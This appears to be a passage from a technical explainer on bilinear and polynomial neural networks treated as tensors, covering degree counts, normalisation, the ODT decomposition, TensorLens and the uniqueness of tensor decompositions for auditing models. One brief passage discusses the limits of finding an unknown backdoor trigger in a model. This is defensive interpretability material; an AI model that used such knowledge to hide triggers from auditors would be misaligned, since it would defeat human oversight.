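where the sum runs over a and b. T is the global tensor, with one output index and four input indices. The formula has the shape of a tree, with B at the root, two copies of A below it, and four copies of the input x at the leaves. Three layers give one copy of the top tensor, two of the middle one and four of the bottom one, so the tree contains seven tensors but only three different ones. *A gentle introduction to tensor networks* (2025) explains why trees are convenient. Cutting any connection splits the network into two separate parts, and an algorithm can treat each part as a matrix.

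Networks with the same global tensor compute the same function, but one polynomial can have several global tensors. The example above also equals h², where h = x₁(x₁ − x₂), so a network that computes h and then squares it has the same output on every input. But the squared entries of T add up to 2.5 in the first network and 2.25 in the second, even after we make each layer's matrices symmetric. Removing the difference would require averaging T over every ordering of its four input indices. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid this because it would mean writing out the global tensor and would destroy the tree. They make each layer symmetric separately instead, so a difference between two global tensors doesn't prove that the functions differ.

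### Counting the coefficients

A term of a degree-n polynomial in d inputs picks n factors from a list of d + 1 items, namely the inputs and the constant 1. Repeats are allowed and order doesn't matter, so the number of possible terms is

C(d + n, n) = (d + n)! / (d! n!)

For two inputs and degree two, this gives six terms: 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². The next table uses 768 inputs, the width of the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019.

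| Bilinear layers | Degree | Coefficients per output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 296,065 |
| 2 | 4 | about 14.7 billion |
| 3 | 8 | about 3 × 10¹⁸ |

Two layers, each with 768 neurons and 768 outputs, have about 3.5 million weights in total, which determine 14.7 billion polynomial coefficients for every output. The coefficients therefore can't vary independently, and a stack of layers can represent only a tiny fraction of all polynomials of its degree. Although the weights determine every coefficient, the coefficients aren't easy to extract.

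### Bilinear attention

In a transformer, the input is a sequence of vectors xₛ, one for each token. Standard attention computes a query Qxₜ at position t and a key Kxₛ and value Vxₛ at each position s, where Q, K and V are matrices. The dot product of the query and each key is a score. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output at position t is the sum of the values multiplied by these weights.

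Neither the exponential nor the division is a polynomial operation. Bilinear attention instead uses two sets of queries and keys and multiplies the two scores:

weight(t, s) = (Q₁xₜ · K₁xₛ)(Q₂xₜ · K₂xₛ)

*Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (Riggs, 2026) also describes a simpler version that squares a single score, which amounts to using the same queries and keys twice.

Each score has one factor from xₜ and one from xₛ, so it has degree two, and the product of two scores has degree four. Multiplying by the value vector adds another factor of xₛ, raising the degree to five. For example, if every token is a single number and every weight matrix is 1, the output at the second position is x₂²x₁³ + x₂⁵.

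Causal masks and rotary position embeddings, two other standard parts of attention, leave the degree unchanged because both multiply by fixed numbers. A causal mask stops a token from attending to later ones by multiplying their weights by 0 and the rest by 1. Rotary position embeddings rotate each query and key by an angle that depends only on its position.

Bilinear attention weights can be negative and needn't add up to 1, so we can't read them as shares of a token's attention. Some designs keep the weights as shares, but their output is no longer a polynomial. The attention layer in *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) replaces the exponential with the fourth power of a rescaled score plus 1, then divides each weight by the total. Its output is therefore a ratio of polynomials, even though the network has no conventional activation functions.

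### The degree of a whole transformer

A polynomial transformer block consists of bilinear attention, which multiplies the degree by 5, followed by a bilinear layer, which multiplies it by 2, so the whole block multiplies the degree by 10. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, don't change this factor, because x + f(x) has the same degree as f(x) whenever f has degree one or more.

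| Layers or blocks | Bilinear layers only | Bilinear attention only | Full blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 25 | 100 |
| 3 | 8 | 125 | 1,000 |
| 12 | 4,096 | about 244 million | 10¹² |

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues' language model has two layers of bilinear attention and no other layers, so it is a polynomial of degree at most 25. It reads up to 512 tokens, each represented by 256 numbers, which gives up to 131,072 inputs. A general polynomial of degree 25 in that many inputs has more than 10¹⁰² coefficients, whereas the model has 2.9 million weights. After training, the coefficients of the highest-degree terms may be very small.

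High degree also makes training difficult. Doubling the input to a bilinear layer without biases multiplies its output by four, and doubling the input to a stack of five such layers multiplies the final output by 2³², or more than four billion. According to *Normalisation*, a chapter of an online tutorial on interpretability, stacking only a few layers makes training extremely unstable. Deep polynomial networks therefore need a way to keep their values in range, and the usual methods involve division.

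### In what sense is RMSNorm polynomial?

RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation in language models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries:

RMSNorm(x) = x / √m(x), where m(x) = (x₁² + … + x_d²) / d

In practice a tiny constant added to m(x) prevents division by zero. This is not a polynomial, yet Riggs writes that RMSNorm "can be treated as a tensor network". For a single bilinear layer without biases, this is nearly true. Scaling the input by a scales the output by a², so

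Bilinear(RMSNorm(x)) = Bilinear(x) / m(x)

With the square root gone, the output is a polynomial divided by m(x), a positive number that is the same for every output. The polynomial alone determines the output's direction, and therefore which class has the highest score. An auditor can ignore m(x) when identifying that class, but needs it to calculate how large a score is.

The argument is weaker for a full transformer. With a residual connection, the output is x + Bilinear(x)/m(x), so m(x) changes the size of the layer's contribution relative to x, and therefore the output's direction. The output is still a ratio of polynomials, (m(x)x + Bilinear(x))/m(x). If the layer has biases, the square root returns, because the layer's linear terms are divided by √m(x) and its quadratic terms by m(x).

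Attention causes a further problem because each position has its own m. A contribution from position s to position t has two factors of xₜ and three of xₛ, so normalisation divides it by m(xₜ) · m(xₛ)^(3/2). This changes the relative sizes of the contributions from different positions. A transformer with RMSNorm in every block is therefore a set of polynomials joined by input-dependent scale factors, rather than one polynomial.

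Two teams avoided this in their small models. Dooms and colleagues divide by an average over many inputs. After training, this average is a constant, so they can absorb it into the weights and the network is exactly polynomial. But *Normalisation* warns that averages fail when the lengths of the inputs vary too much, so the method may not work in deeper networks. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues divide only once, just before the final scores, by a single number computed from the first token, so everything before that division is polynomial.

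### Other parts that are not polynomial

Query-key normalisation rescales every query and key before taking their dot products. Riggs used it in his models of about 500 million parameters and says that it is not a tensor network. The two sets of queries and keys in bilinear attention generally have different lengths, so the square roots from the normalisation don't cancel.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many sub-layers, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. A router scores the experts and picks those with the highest scores. The output can jump when two experts swap places in this ranking, so the model as a whole is not a polynomial. If we fix the choice of experts, the rest can still be polynomial, but the auditor again has a separate case for each choice. Choosing two experts out of eight gives 28 possibilities per layer, or about 2 × 10¹⁷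 possible routes for a single token over twelve layers.

The final softmax, which turns a language model's scores into probabilities, isn't polynomial either, but an audit can work with the scores and convert the result at the end. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, and the ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their scores.

Even one non-polynomial layer can make an exact calculation inexact. *Reading Why* (2026) describes a text model that is polynomial once the totals that normalise its attention are held fixed. Replacing its bilinear layer with a GELU layer lowered accuracy only from 79.0% to 77.1%. But the shares of the model's score that a standard method assigned to the input words no longer added up exactly to that score. The median gap was 0.004 and the largest was 6.

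### Measuring a tensor too large to write down

Dooms and colleagues' main network has three bilinear layers, each with 256 inputs and a constant, and produces ten scores. Its global tensor would have 10 × 257⁸ entries, or about 2 × 10²⁰. We can still compute its squared size, the sum of its squared entries, with a few matrix multiplications.

The calculation relies on a shortcut for neurons. Multiplying one neuron's matrix, wvᵀ, entry by entry with another's, w′v′ᵀ, and adding up the results gives (w·w′)(v·v′), so two dot products of short vectors replace a sum over a whole matrix.

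Write the first layer as U₁((W₁x) ⊙ (V₁x)), where U₁ combines the neurons into outputs. Applying the shortcut to every pair of neurons gives

G₁ = ½U₁[(W₁W₁ᵀ) ⊙ (V₁V₁ᵀ) + (W₁V₁ᵀ) ⊙ (V₁W₁ᵀ)]U₁ᵀ

This is a Gram matrix, whose entry in row a and column b is the dot product of the symmetric interaction matrices for outputs a and b. The second term inside the brackets is there because making the matrices symmetric swaps the roles of w and v.

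The second layer reads the first layer's outputs, and G₁ records how much those overlap. We therefore insert G₁ into each product:

G₂ = ½U₂[(W₂G₁W₂ᵀ) ⊙ (V₂G₁V₂ᵀ) + (W₂G₁V₂ᵀ) ⊙ (V₂G₁W₂ᵀ)]U₂ᵀ

The diagonal entries of G₂ add up to the squared size of the two-layer network's global tensor.

For the network y = (x₁ − x₂)² · x₁², the matrices W₁ and V₁ both have the rows (1, −1) and (1, 0), and U₁ does nothing. The formula gives a G₁ with rows (4, 1) and (1, 1). In the second layer W₂ = (1, 0), V₂ = (0, 1) and U₂ = 1, so

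G₂ = ½(4 × 1 + 1 × 1) = 2.5

which matches the sum over all 16 entries of T. Each additional layer requires one more step of the same kind, so the work grows in proportion to depth, while the number of input indices doubles with every layer. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, who give the recursion in this form and credit the idea to Dooms and colleagues, use it with the weights of two different networks to measure how similar they are.

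### Finding the directions that matter

Dooms and colleagues also wanted to know which parts of a deep network most affect its output. Looking at each layer's weights separately can mislead, because the numbers passed between layers have no fixed scale. We could double h₁ in the example and halve every weight that multiplies it without changing the output. We could also mix h₁ and h₂ in one layer and unmix them in the next. A large weight may therefore have little effect on the output.

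The ODT algorithm, named for its three steps, chooses new coordinates for each connection between layers based on the coordinates' effect on the whole network.

**Orthogonalisation** works through the layers from the input up. The algorithm flattens each layer's tensor into a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs. It factors this matrix into RQ, where the rows of Q are perpendicular and have length 1. It keeps Q as the new layer and multiplies R into both inputs of the next layer. Afterwards, the Gram matrix of everything below any connection is the identity, and the final matrix, F, which produces the scores, holds all the information about relative size.

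**Diagonalisation** starts at the output and works down. For a two-layer network whose orthogonalised tensors are A and B, the first Gram matrix is H₃ = FᵀF. The next two are

H₂[a, a′] = Σ B[k; a, b] · H₃[k, k′] · B[k′; a′, b]

H₁[i, i′] = Σ A[a; i, j] · H₂[a, a′] · A[a′; i′, j]

where each sum runs over every index that doesn't appear on the left. Both copies of B share the index b because the branch below it now has the identity as its Gram matrix. The eigenvectors of H₂ are directions in the hidden numbers that pass from the first layer to the second, and each eigenvalue measures how much of the global tensor's squared size goes through that direction. H₁ does the same for the numbers that enter the first layer.

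**Truncation** removes the directions with the smallest eigenvalues. The tree for a network with L layers has 2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1 connections, counting all copies, so a three-layer network has 15. If the directions removed at each of these 15 connections account for at most a fraction ε²/15 of the squared size, the global tensor changes by at most a fraction ε of its size. Dooms and colleagues leave turning this into a limit on the loss to future work. For a single input, the error in the scores is at most the size of the change in the tensor times the input's length (including the constant 1) to the eighth power, so the guarantee is very weak when that length is large.

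For layers of width h, the running time grows as h⁴ and the memory as h³. Dooms and colleagues expect memory to run out first. At a width of 4,096, each layer's full tensor would have about 69 billion entries.

### Three layers that behave almost like one

Dooms and colleagues trained their networks, which they call χ-nets, on SVHN, a collection of house-number digits cropped from street photographs. At every depth from one to four layers, the χ-net was between 1.5 and 2.2 percentage points less accurate than a ReLU network, although the abstract describes the two as equally accurate. The three-layer χ-net scored 85.4%.

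ODT could remove about 70% of this network's hidden dimensions without lowering its accuracy, and about 90% with a small drop. An ordinary decomposition of each layer separately did not reveal this redundancy. The next table compares the effective number of dimensions at each connection, where dimensions with small singular values count for less.

| Connection | Each layer separately | ODT |
|---|---|---|
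| Embedding to layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Layer 3 to scores | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The numbers at the first two connections are low because one dimension, the constant 1, dominates. Products with the constant made up about 90% of the size of the interaction matrices in the first two layers. Multiplying by a constant is linear, so these layers mostly computed weighted sums, and most of the multiplication between variables took place in the third. The network could reach degree eight but behaved much like a polynomial of degree two. This fits the accuracy figures, since a one-layer χ-net scored 83.8% and a purely linear model scored 23%.

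Because the early layers were nearly linear, Dooms and colleagues could trace the leading eigenvectors of the third layer back to the pixels, where they looked like typical digits. Dooms and colleagues also explained the network's scores for a photograph of a 3 that resembled a 9. The most active feature favoured 9, but many small negative terms together lowered the score for 9 to just below the score for 3.

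The whole-network analysis worked on a real three-layer model partly because the model turned out to be simple. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper networks to have interactions across several layers that are harder to interpret. The 90% figure measures the size of the weights, not how much they matter for particular images.

The new coordinates also have drawbacks. In the online discussion of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues' work, one contributor noted that ODT leaves dense connections between the directions in neighbouring layers, which makes it hard to explain later features in terms of earlier ones. ODT also forces the directions to be at right angles, like the eigenvectors of a single layer. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, have since proposed a general theory of restructuring a model into simpler parts without changing its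 function.

### Ordinary transformers as tensors that change with the input

We can also write an ordinary transformer as a tensor, if we accept a different tensor for every input. In *TensorLens*, Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) first run the model on a text and record every quantity that makes it nonlinear. They then treat the softmax weights and the divisors in the normalisation layers as constants, and replace each activation function φ(z) with multiplication by the recorded value of φ(z)/z, much like Sharkey's modifier. This makes each layer linear, so they can multiply the layers together.

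For a text of L tokens with D numbers each, the result is an L × D × L × D tensor, with one entry for the effect of each input number on each output number. With 128 tokens and 768 numbers per token, it has nearly 10 billion entries. The experiments used models with up to a billion parameters.

Atad and colleagues tested TensorLens by using it to rank the parts of an input by importance, masking the highest-ranked parts first, and measuring how much the model's final internal state changed. The method clearly outperformed earlier ways of combining attention patterns on an image model and on BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions. The results were less conclusive on models that predict the next word.

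The tensor reproduces the model's output exactly on the input used to build it, but doesn't reliably predict the output on other inputs. If we freeze the two-neuron ReLU network for XOR at the input (½, 0), only the first neuron is active and the formula is x₁ + x₂. At (1, 1) this formula gives 2, while the network outputs 0.

Atad and colleagues prove a limit on the error when the input changes. But that limit depends partly on how much the transformer's own output changes, which an auditor doesn't know without running the new input. TensorLens can therefore help explain a model's behaviour on inputs someone has already chosen. It can't find an unknown trigger, because the tensor for a text without the trigger records only the softmax weights and activation values from that text.

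## Tensor decompositions and whether their parts are unique

To explain a layer, an auditor has to split its tensor into parts and say what each part does. The explanation means little if other parts would fit equally well. Take an output that adds two squares:

y₁ = x₁² + (x₁ + x₂)²

It seems to respond to x₁ and to the sum x₁ + x₂. But the same polynomial also equals

y₁ = 2(x₁ + ½x₂)² + ½x₂²

and infinitely many other pairs of squares add up to it. Eigenvectors select one pair by insisting on right angles, but the network may not have learned features at right angles.

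A second output can settle the matter. Suppose the same two squares also produce

y₂ = x₁² − (x₁ + x₂)²

If two other squares produced both outputs, we could solve for those squares, so each would be a weighted sum s·y₁ + t·y₂. This sum equals (s + t)x₁² + (s − t)(x₁ + x₂)², which is a multiple of a single square only if one term is zero, so t = s or t = −s. The original squares are therefore the only possible parts, apart from scaling. A third-order tensor often splits in only one way, but a matrix rarely does unless we add a rule, such as requiring its parts to be at right angles.

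### Higher-order SVD

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of terms σpqᵀ. The directions p are at right angles to one another, and so are the directions q. The singular values σ are ordered from largest to smallest, and the first k terms approximate the matrix with the smallest error that any k such terms can achieve.

A higher-order SVD flattens a tensor into a matrix and then takes the SVD of that matrix. In the simplest version, which Pearce and colleagues use, each row of the matrix holds one output's interaction matrix, written out as a single line of numbers. The result is a ranked list of output directions, each with its own interaction matrix, so the auditor doesn't need to know in advance which outputs matter.

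For the two outputs above, the first term accounts for 86% of the tensor's squared size. Its output direction is 0.88y₁ − 0.47y₂, which equals 0.41x₁² + 1.35(x₁ + x₂)². The largest term therefore mixes the two squares that we know to be the parts.

The full version flattens the tensor once along each index and takes the SVD of each resulting matrix. This gives a set of perpendicular directions for every index, and a core tensor that holds the weight of each combination of directions. If we keep only the leading directions of a third-order tensor, the squared error is at most the sum of the squared singular values dropped from the three SVDs. Any approximation with the same numbers of directions has a squared error at least as large as the contribution of any one SVD to that sum, so the error from keeping the leading directions is at most √3 times the smallest possible.

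This is a special case of the Tucker decomposition, which allows any directions, not only perpendicular ones. In the general case, we can mix the directions with any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the core. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) concludes that one can't directly interpret the individual vectors and core entries. Requiring perpendicular directions restricts this freedom but doesn't always remove it. For example, when two singular values are equal, we can still rotate their directions into each other.

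### Tensor trains

A tensor train stores a tensor with N indices as a chain of N small tensors, called cores, in which neighbouring cores share one index. Fixing the N original indices selects one matrix from each core, and multiplying these matrices in order gives the tensor's entry at those indices.

The tensor-train format suits tensors with many indices. A tensor with eight indices of 257 values each has about 2 × 10¹⁹ entries. If each shared index takes 100 values, the format stores about 15 million numbers. A sequence of SVDs computes the cores, with an error at most √(N − 1) times the smallest possible for cores of that size, where N is the number of indices in the tensor.

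However, the shared indices have no fixed meaning, because we can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between two neighboring cores without changing the tensor, just as we can mix the hidden numbers in one layer and unmix them in the next. A tensor train is therefore useful for calculating with a network, but its cores are not natural parts to name.

### CP decomposition and the neurons of a layer

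The CP decomposition writes a tensor as a sum of terms, each the outer product of one vector per index. A bilinear layer already has this form, because each neuron contributes the outer product of its output weights u and its two sets of input weights, w and v. A layer with 3,072 neurons is therefore a CP decomposition with 3,072 terms. It is unique if no different set of 3,072 neurons gives the same tensor.

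| Decomposition | What it returns | Error after shortening | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-order SVD | Perpendicular directions for each index, and a core | At most √N times the best | Signs, and directions with equal singular values |
| Tensor train | A chain of small cores | At most √(N − 1) times the best | Any invertible mixing between neighbouring cores |
| CP | A list of terms with one vector per index | No general guarantee | Under suitable conditions, only the order and scaling of the terms |

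Tarasov and colleagues describe CP as the only common format with a uniqueness guarantee, and therefore the natural choice when the parts should be meaningful.

### Kruskal's condition on a typical layer

The best-known guarantee comes from a theorem that Joseph Kruskal proved in 1977. It uses the k-rank of a list of vectors, which is the largest number k such that any k vectors from the list are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. For a decomposition with R terms, let k_U, k_W and k_V be the k-ranks of the output weights and the two sets of input weights. The decomposition is unique if

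k_U + k_W + k_V ≥ 2R + 2

The two-output example just meets this condition. Its input weights are (1, 0) and (1, 1) on both sides, and its output weights are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each of the three k-ranks is 2, so their sum is 6, which equals 2R + 2. With y₁ alone, the output weights are 1 and 1, which are multiples of each other, so their k-rank is 1. The sum falls to 5 and the guarantee no longer applies, which is consistent with y₁ having more than one decomposition.

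In a layer with 768 inputs, 768 outputs and 3,072 neurons, each vector has 768 entries, so no k-rank can exceed 768 and the three k-ranks add up to at most 2,304. Kruskal's condition requires a sum of at least 6,146. At this width, the condition can hold for at most 1,151 neurons, and a typical layer has nearly three times as many. The decomposition may still be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Even for smaller layers, the condition can be impractical to check, since finding a k-rank may require examining an enormous number of subsets of the vectors.

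### Uniqueness for almost all weights

Other theorems establish generic uniqueness, which holds for all weights except a set of probability zero, but they do not certify any particular set of weights. *On generic identifiability of 3-tensors of small rank* (Chiantini and Ottaviani, 2011) proves by induction on the size of the tensor that a general 768 × 768 × 768 tensor with up to 65,536 terms has only one decomposition. *Generic uniqueness conditions for the canonical polyadic decomposition and INDSCAL* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2014) lists another bound, for complex numbers, that reaches about 196,000 terms at this width. This is close to the limit, because a decomposition with more than 196,778 terms has more adjustable numbers than the tensor has entries.

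So 3,072 neurons are well within range if we treat the layer's two sets of input weights as separate. But trained weights aren't random. For instance, training might leave two neurons with proportional output weights, which has probability zero in random weights. An auditor can't tell from the theorems whether a given trained layer is one of the exceptions.

### What changes when only the symmetric part counts

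These results also concern the wrong tensor, because the function fixes only the symmetric part. After we symmetrise the tensor, a neuron's matrix is ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ), which generally has rank two and so needs two squares instead of one term. The two squares are not unique. For any non-zero number t,

x₁x₂ = ¼(tx₁ + x₂/t)² − ¼(tx₁ − x₂/t)²

Setting t = 1 gives the eigenvectors, but every other value of t is equally valid. A decomposition of the layer that splits each neuron into squares like this can't be unique, and the generic theorems don't apply to it, because the two squares from each neuron must have the same output weights.

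The product itself is more stable, because polynomials factor in only one way. The factors of x₁x₂ are x₁ and x₂, apart from scaling. The natural part of a bilinear layer is therefore a product of two weighted sums, together with its output weights. Splitting the layer into such parts is a block term decomposition, a sum of small Tucker decompositions, which Tarasov and colleagues say is unique only under additional conditions.

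Counting suggests that the products are usually unique. Apart from scaling, 3,072 neurons have about 7.1 million adjustable numbers, and the symmetrised tensor has about 227 million distinct entries to constrain them. This isn't a proof, however, and particular layers can fail. If two neurons have the same output weights, we can regroup their products, since

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ = x₁(x₂ + x₃) + x₃(x₄ − x₁)

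Uniqueness results are stronger for layers that compute only squares (W = V). With 768 inputs and outputs, a theorem by Domanov and De Lathauwer covers up to 1,481 neurons, which is again fewer than 3,072. The limit comes from having too few outputs. If the layer had at least as many outputs as neurons, another of their theorems would cover up to 294,528 neurons.

*On complex and real identifiability of tensors* (2018) says that, over the complex numbers, a tensor's decomposition is expected to be unique when it has fewer terms than a random tensor of the same shape would need. Here a random tensor would need more than 147,000 squares. It would be surprising if a decomposition into 3,072 squares were not unique, but these theorems don't prove that it is.

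### Finding the smallest decomposition is hard

The auditor already has one decomposition, because the neurons are in the weights. But a layer with one neuron more than it needs has infinitely many. For example, two neurons can compute x₁x₂ as

x₁(x₂ + cx₁) − c·x₁·x₁

for any number c. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, prove the corresponding result for networks that raise weighted sums to a power. Before treating the neurons as the only possible parts, an auditor would therefore need to know whether fewer would do, which is a question about the tensor's rank.

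*Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard* (Hillar and Lim, 2009) shows that computing this rank is NP-hard over the real and complex numbers, using an argument that Håstad made for the rational numbers in 1990. Finding the single term closest to a given third-order tensor is also NP-hard. For matrices, the SVD solves both problems quickly. Finding the closest term remains NP-hard for symmetric tensors, but the paper only conjectures that computing symmetric rank is NP-hard.

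Hillar and Lim show that finding tensor eigenvalues is hard by starting from the problem of colouring a graph's points with three colours so that no connected points match. They write each colour as a cube root of 1 and turn the colouring rules into quadratic equations, which have a non-zero solution exactly when a valid colouring exists. A graph with only four points becomes 35 equations in 35 unknowns.

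Approximation has another problem, which is that a best answer may not exist. Consider a layer with the outputs 2x₁x₂ and x₁². Two neurons compute it, but no two squares can. Now let A = (x₁ + x₂/n)² and B = x₁². Then

nA − nB = 2x₁x₂ + x₂²/n and A = x₁² + 2x₁x₂/n + x₂²/n²

As n grows, both errors shrink towards zero, so two squares can come as close as we like without ever being exact. The weights n and −n grow without limit, and the two squares become almost identical. An auditor who interpreted them separately would see two huge effects that nearly cancel. According to Tarasov and colleagues, tensors without a best approximation can fill a region of positive volume, so this isn't confined to rare cases.

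### Methods that work in practice

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and some ordinary cases are easy. When a layer of squares has no more neurons than inputs, an eigenvector calculation can recover the neurons exactly. For example, the two outputs at the start of this section have interaction matrices Q₁, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and Q₂, with rows (0, −1) and (−1, −1). Multiplying Q₂ by the inverse of Q₁ gives a matrix with rows (1, −2) and (0, −1). Its eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are the weights inside the two original squares.

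This method needs the neurons' input weights to be linearly independent. It can't recover 3,072 neurons from 768 inputs, because a matrix with 768 rows has at most 768 independent eigenvectors.

For larger problems, the usual method is alternating least squares. It fixes two of the three sets of vectors, solves a linear problem for the third, and repeats this for each set in turn. The error never increases, but the procedure may stop at a poor solution, so users try several random starting points. They also have to guess the number of terms. Tarasov and colleagues note that researchers often require the vectors to be non-negative, perpendicular or sparse, which makes the fit more stable and uniqueness easier to obtain. Reaching the same terms from many starting points is evidence of uniqueness, but not proof.

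### Which functions can a deep network express?

*On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Kileel, Trager and Bruna, 2019) studies the set of polynomials that a deep network architecture can produce. The networks alternate weight matrices with an activation that raises each number to a fixed power r. With r = 2, the activation squares each number, as in a bilinear layer with W = V. The paper measures expressive power by the dimension of this set, which is the number of independent ways its polynomials can vary.

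One of their examples has two inputs, two hidden neurons and three outputs. The network can't produce every combination of three quadratic polynomials in two variables, even though it has ten weights and the polynomials have only nine coefficients. Its outputs are all weighted sums of the same two squares, so they are linearly dependent. The set of functions it can produce has eight dimensions, two fewer than the number of weights, because each hidden neuron can be rescaled without changing the function. For example, we can double a neuron's input weights and divide its output weights by four.

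In general the dimension is at most the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons, and it also can't exceed the number of coefficients. To calculate it for small networks, Kileel and colleagues choose random weights, compute the derivative of every coefficient with respect to every weight, and find the rank of the resulting matrix.

They also prove that, with d inputs, a single layer of 2d − 2 neurons prevents a sufficiently deep network from covering all polynomials of its degree, however wide the other layers are. For 768 inputs, this width is 1,534. Real networks fall far short of covering all polynomials anyway. This helps an auditor, because when a network has fewer free weights than its polynomial has coefficients, fewer choices of weights may produce the same function.

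*Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks* (Finkel, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) confirms a conjecture by Kileel and colleagues that, if no layer has width one, the dimension reaches its theoretical maximum once the power is high enough. Networks whose layers all have the same width reach their maximum without a high power.

### When does the function determine the weights?

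Usevich and colleagues study the reverse problem of recovering the weights from the function. Neurons can always be reordered or rescaled without changing the function, so they treat weight settings that differ only in these ways as the same. They call an architecture finitely identifiable if, for almost all weights, only finitely many settings give the same function, and globally identifiable if only one does. An architecture is finitely identifiable exactly when the dimension equals the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons.

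Their main theorem reduces the problem for a deep network to one about pairs of successive weight matrices. The whole network is finitely identifiable if each pair is, with the number of inputs to each later pair capped at the width of the narrowest earlier layer. It follows that a network with squaring activations is finitely identifiable if its layers never get wider and it has at least two outputs.

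The typical layer widens from 768 to 3,072 before narrowing again, so this result doesn't cover it. Another of their conditions guarantees global identifiability for such a layer if the power is at least

(2 × 3,072 − 768) / 767 ≈ 7.01

Because the power must be a whole number, the guarantee starts at eighth powers and doesn't cover squares. For squares, identifiability is impossible if the layer has more than 295,296 neurons. The theorems are also about powers of a single sum, whereas a bilinear layer multiplies two different sums, and a transformer adds attention and residual connections.

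Some warning signs are easy to check. Usevich and colleagues show that a network of powers can't have a unique decomposition if two neurons in a layer have proportional input weights, or if a neuron has no effect on the next layer. Passing these checks doesn't guarantee uniqueness, even when the network is small. Their own counterexample has the outputs

(x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)²

One network computes x₁² and x₂², then squares their sum and their difference to give the outputs (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)². Another network gets the same outputs by first computing (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)². It then takes half their sum, which is x₁² + x₂², and half their difference, which is 2x₁x₂, and squares both. The first square is the first output, and subtracting the second square, 4x₁²x₂², from it gives the second output.

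Each pair of successive weight matrices is unique by itself, yet the two networks compute the same function with different neurons. An auditor of one network would report that its first layer detects the two inputs, while an auditor of the other would report that it detects their sum and difference. Both would be correct, but neither description follows from the function alone. Usevich and colleagues conjecture that such cases are exceptions and that almost all weights in architectures covered by their theorem are unique.

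### Parts that are curved sets

So far each part has been a square or a product. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) looks for larger parts in a model's activations. A single bilinear feature is large within cone-shaped regions. The sum of several is also a quadratic form, but it can have a more complicated shape. For example, x₁² + x₂² has the same value at every point on a circle around the origin. A sparse autoencoder would have to cover that circle with many directions.

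The follow-up, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, trains such a network to reconstruct the matrix xxᵀ instead of the activations x. Its entries are the products of every pair of numbers in x, so the features have to capture which numbers are large together. Like a bilinear layer without biases, the method can't distinguish x from −x.

The researchers compared three kinds of feature on Qwen 3.5, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters: single squares, combinations of a few squares from a shared list, and unrestricted quadratic forms. Reconstruction was worst with single squares and best with unrestricted forms. But the unrestricted forms used most of the available dimensions, which makes them hard to picture. Five dimensions were enough to capture most of the combinations well. One combination distinguished "in" before a time from "in" before a place.

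They then trained autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training encouraged sparse activations, and compared them using only their weights. Individual features agreed by 15–50%, but the spaces spanned by the full sets of features agreed by more than 90% when the sparsity settings were similar. The data therefore seem to determine the overall space much better than they determine its division into features. They suggest asking which division is easiest to interpret, instead of which is the true one.

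### A unique part need not be meaningful

Uniqueness always depends on a rule about what counts as a part. For the two outputs at the start of this section, the higher-order SVD has a unique first term, up to sign, because its singular values differ, but that term still mixes two squares. CP separates them because it allows only single squares as parts. A rule that allowed products or ellipsoids could give different parts. We can prove mathematically that a rule allows only one decomposition, but not that its parts are the easiest way to understand the network's behaviour.

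Meaningful descriptions can also fail to be unique. In Usevich and colleagues' counterexample, the same function can be computed from the two inputs or from their sum and difference, and both descriptions are clear. An auditor can use either, as long as the conclusions don't depend on the choice.

The uniqueness of a decomposition isn't evidence that its terms are meaningful. The clearest example is an untrained layer, which has learned nothing. Its weights are random, and the generic uniqueness theorems hold with probability one for random weights, so the terms of its tensor are unique. It is less certain that the theorems apply to a trained layer.

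## Reading coefficients from a deep network: results from algebraic complexity

A polynomial can have many decompositions into parts but only one coefficient for each term, so asking for a coefficient avoids the ambiguity of asking for a decomposition. But some coefficients are extremely hard to compute, even when the network is small and runs almost instantly.

A network with polynomial activations already expresses its output as an algebraic circuit, a computation that starts from inputs and constants, uses only addition and multiplication, and can reuse intermediate results. The size of a circuit is the number of operations in it. To run the circuit, we replace the inputs with numbers and carry out each operation once. To read off a coefficient, however, we would have to multiply out the brackets and collect like terms, and the number of terms can grow exponentially with the size of the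 circuit.

### Multiplying n weighted sums

Take n inputs and an n × n matrix A, and let each row of A hold the weights of one weighted sum. The network multiplies all n sums together. Its first bilinear layer multiplies them in pairs, the next layer multiplies the results in pairs, and so on, which takes log₂(n) layers. With n = 2 and the rows (a, b) and (c, d), one layer is enough:

(ax₁ + bx₂)(cx₁ + dx₂) = acx₁² + (ad + bc)x₁x₂ + bdx₂²

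The product x₁x₂ arises in two ways, because we can take x₁ from the first bracket and x₂ from the second, or the reverse. For larger n, the term x₁x₂⋯xₙ arises whenever we take a different input from each bracket. If σ(i) is the number of the input taken from bracket i, the coefficient is

perm(A) = Σ A[1, σ(1)] · A[2, σ(2)] · … · A[n, σ(n)]

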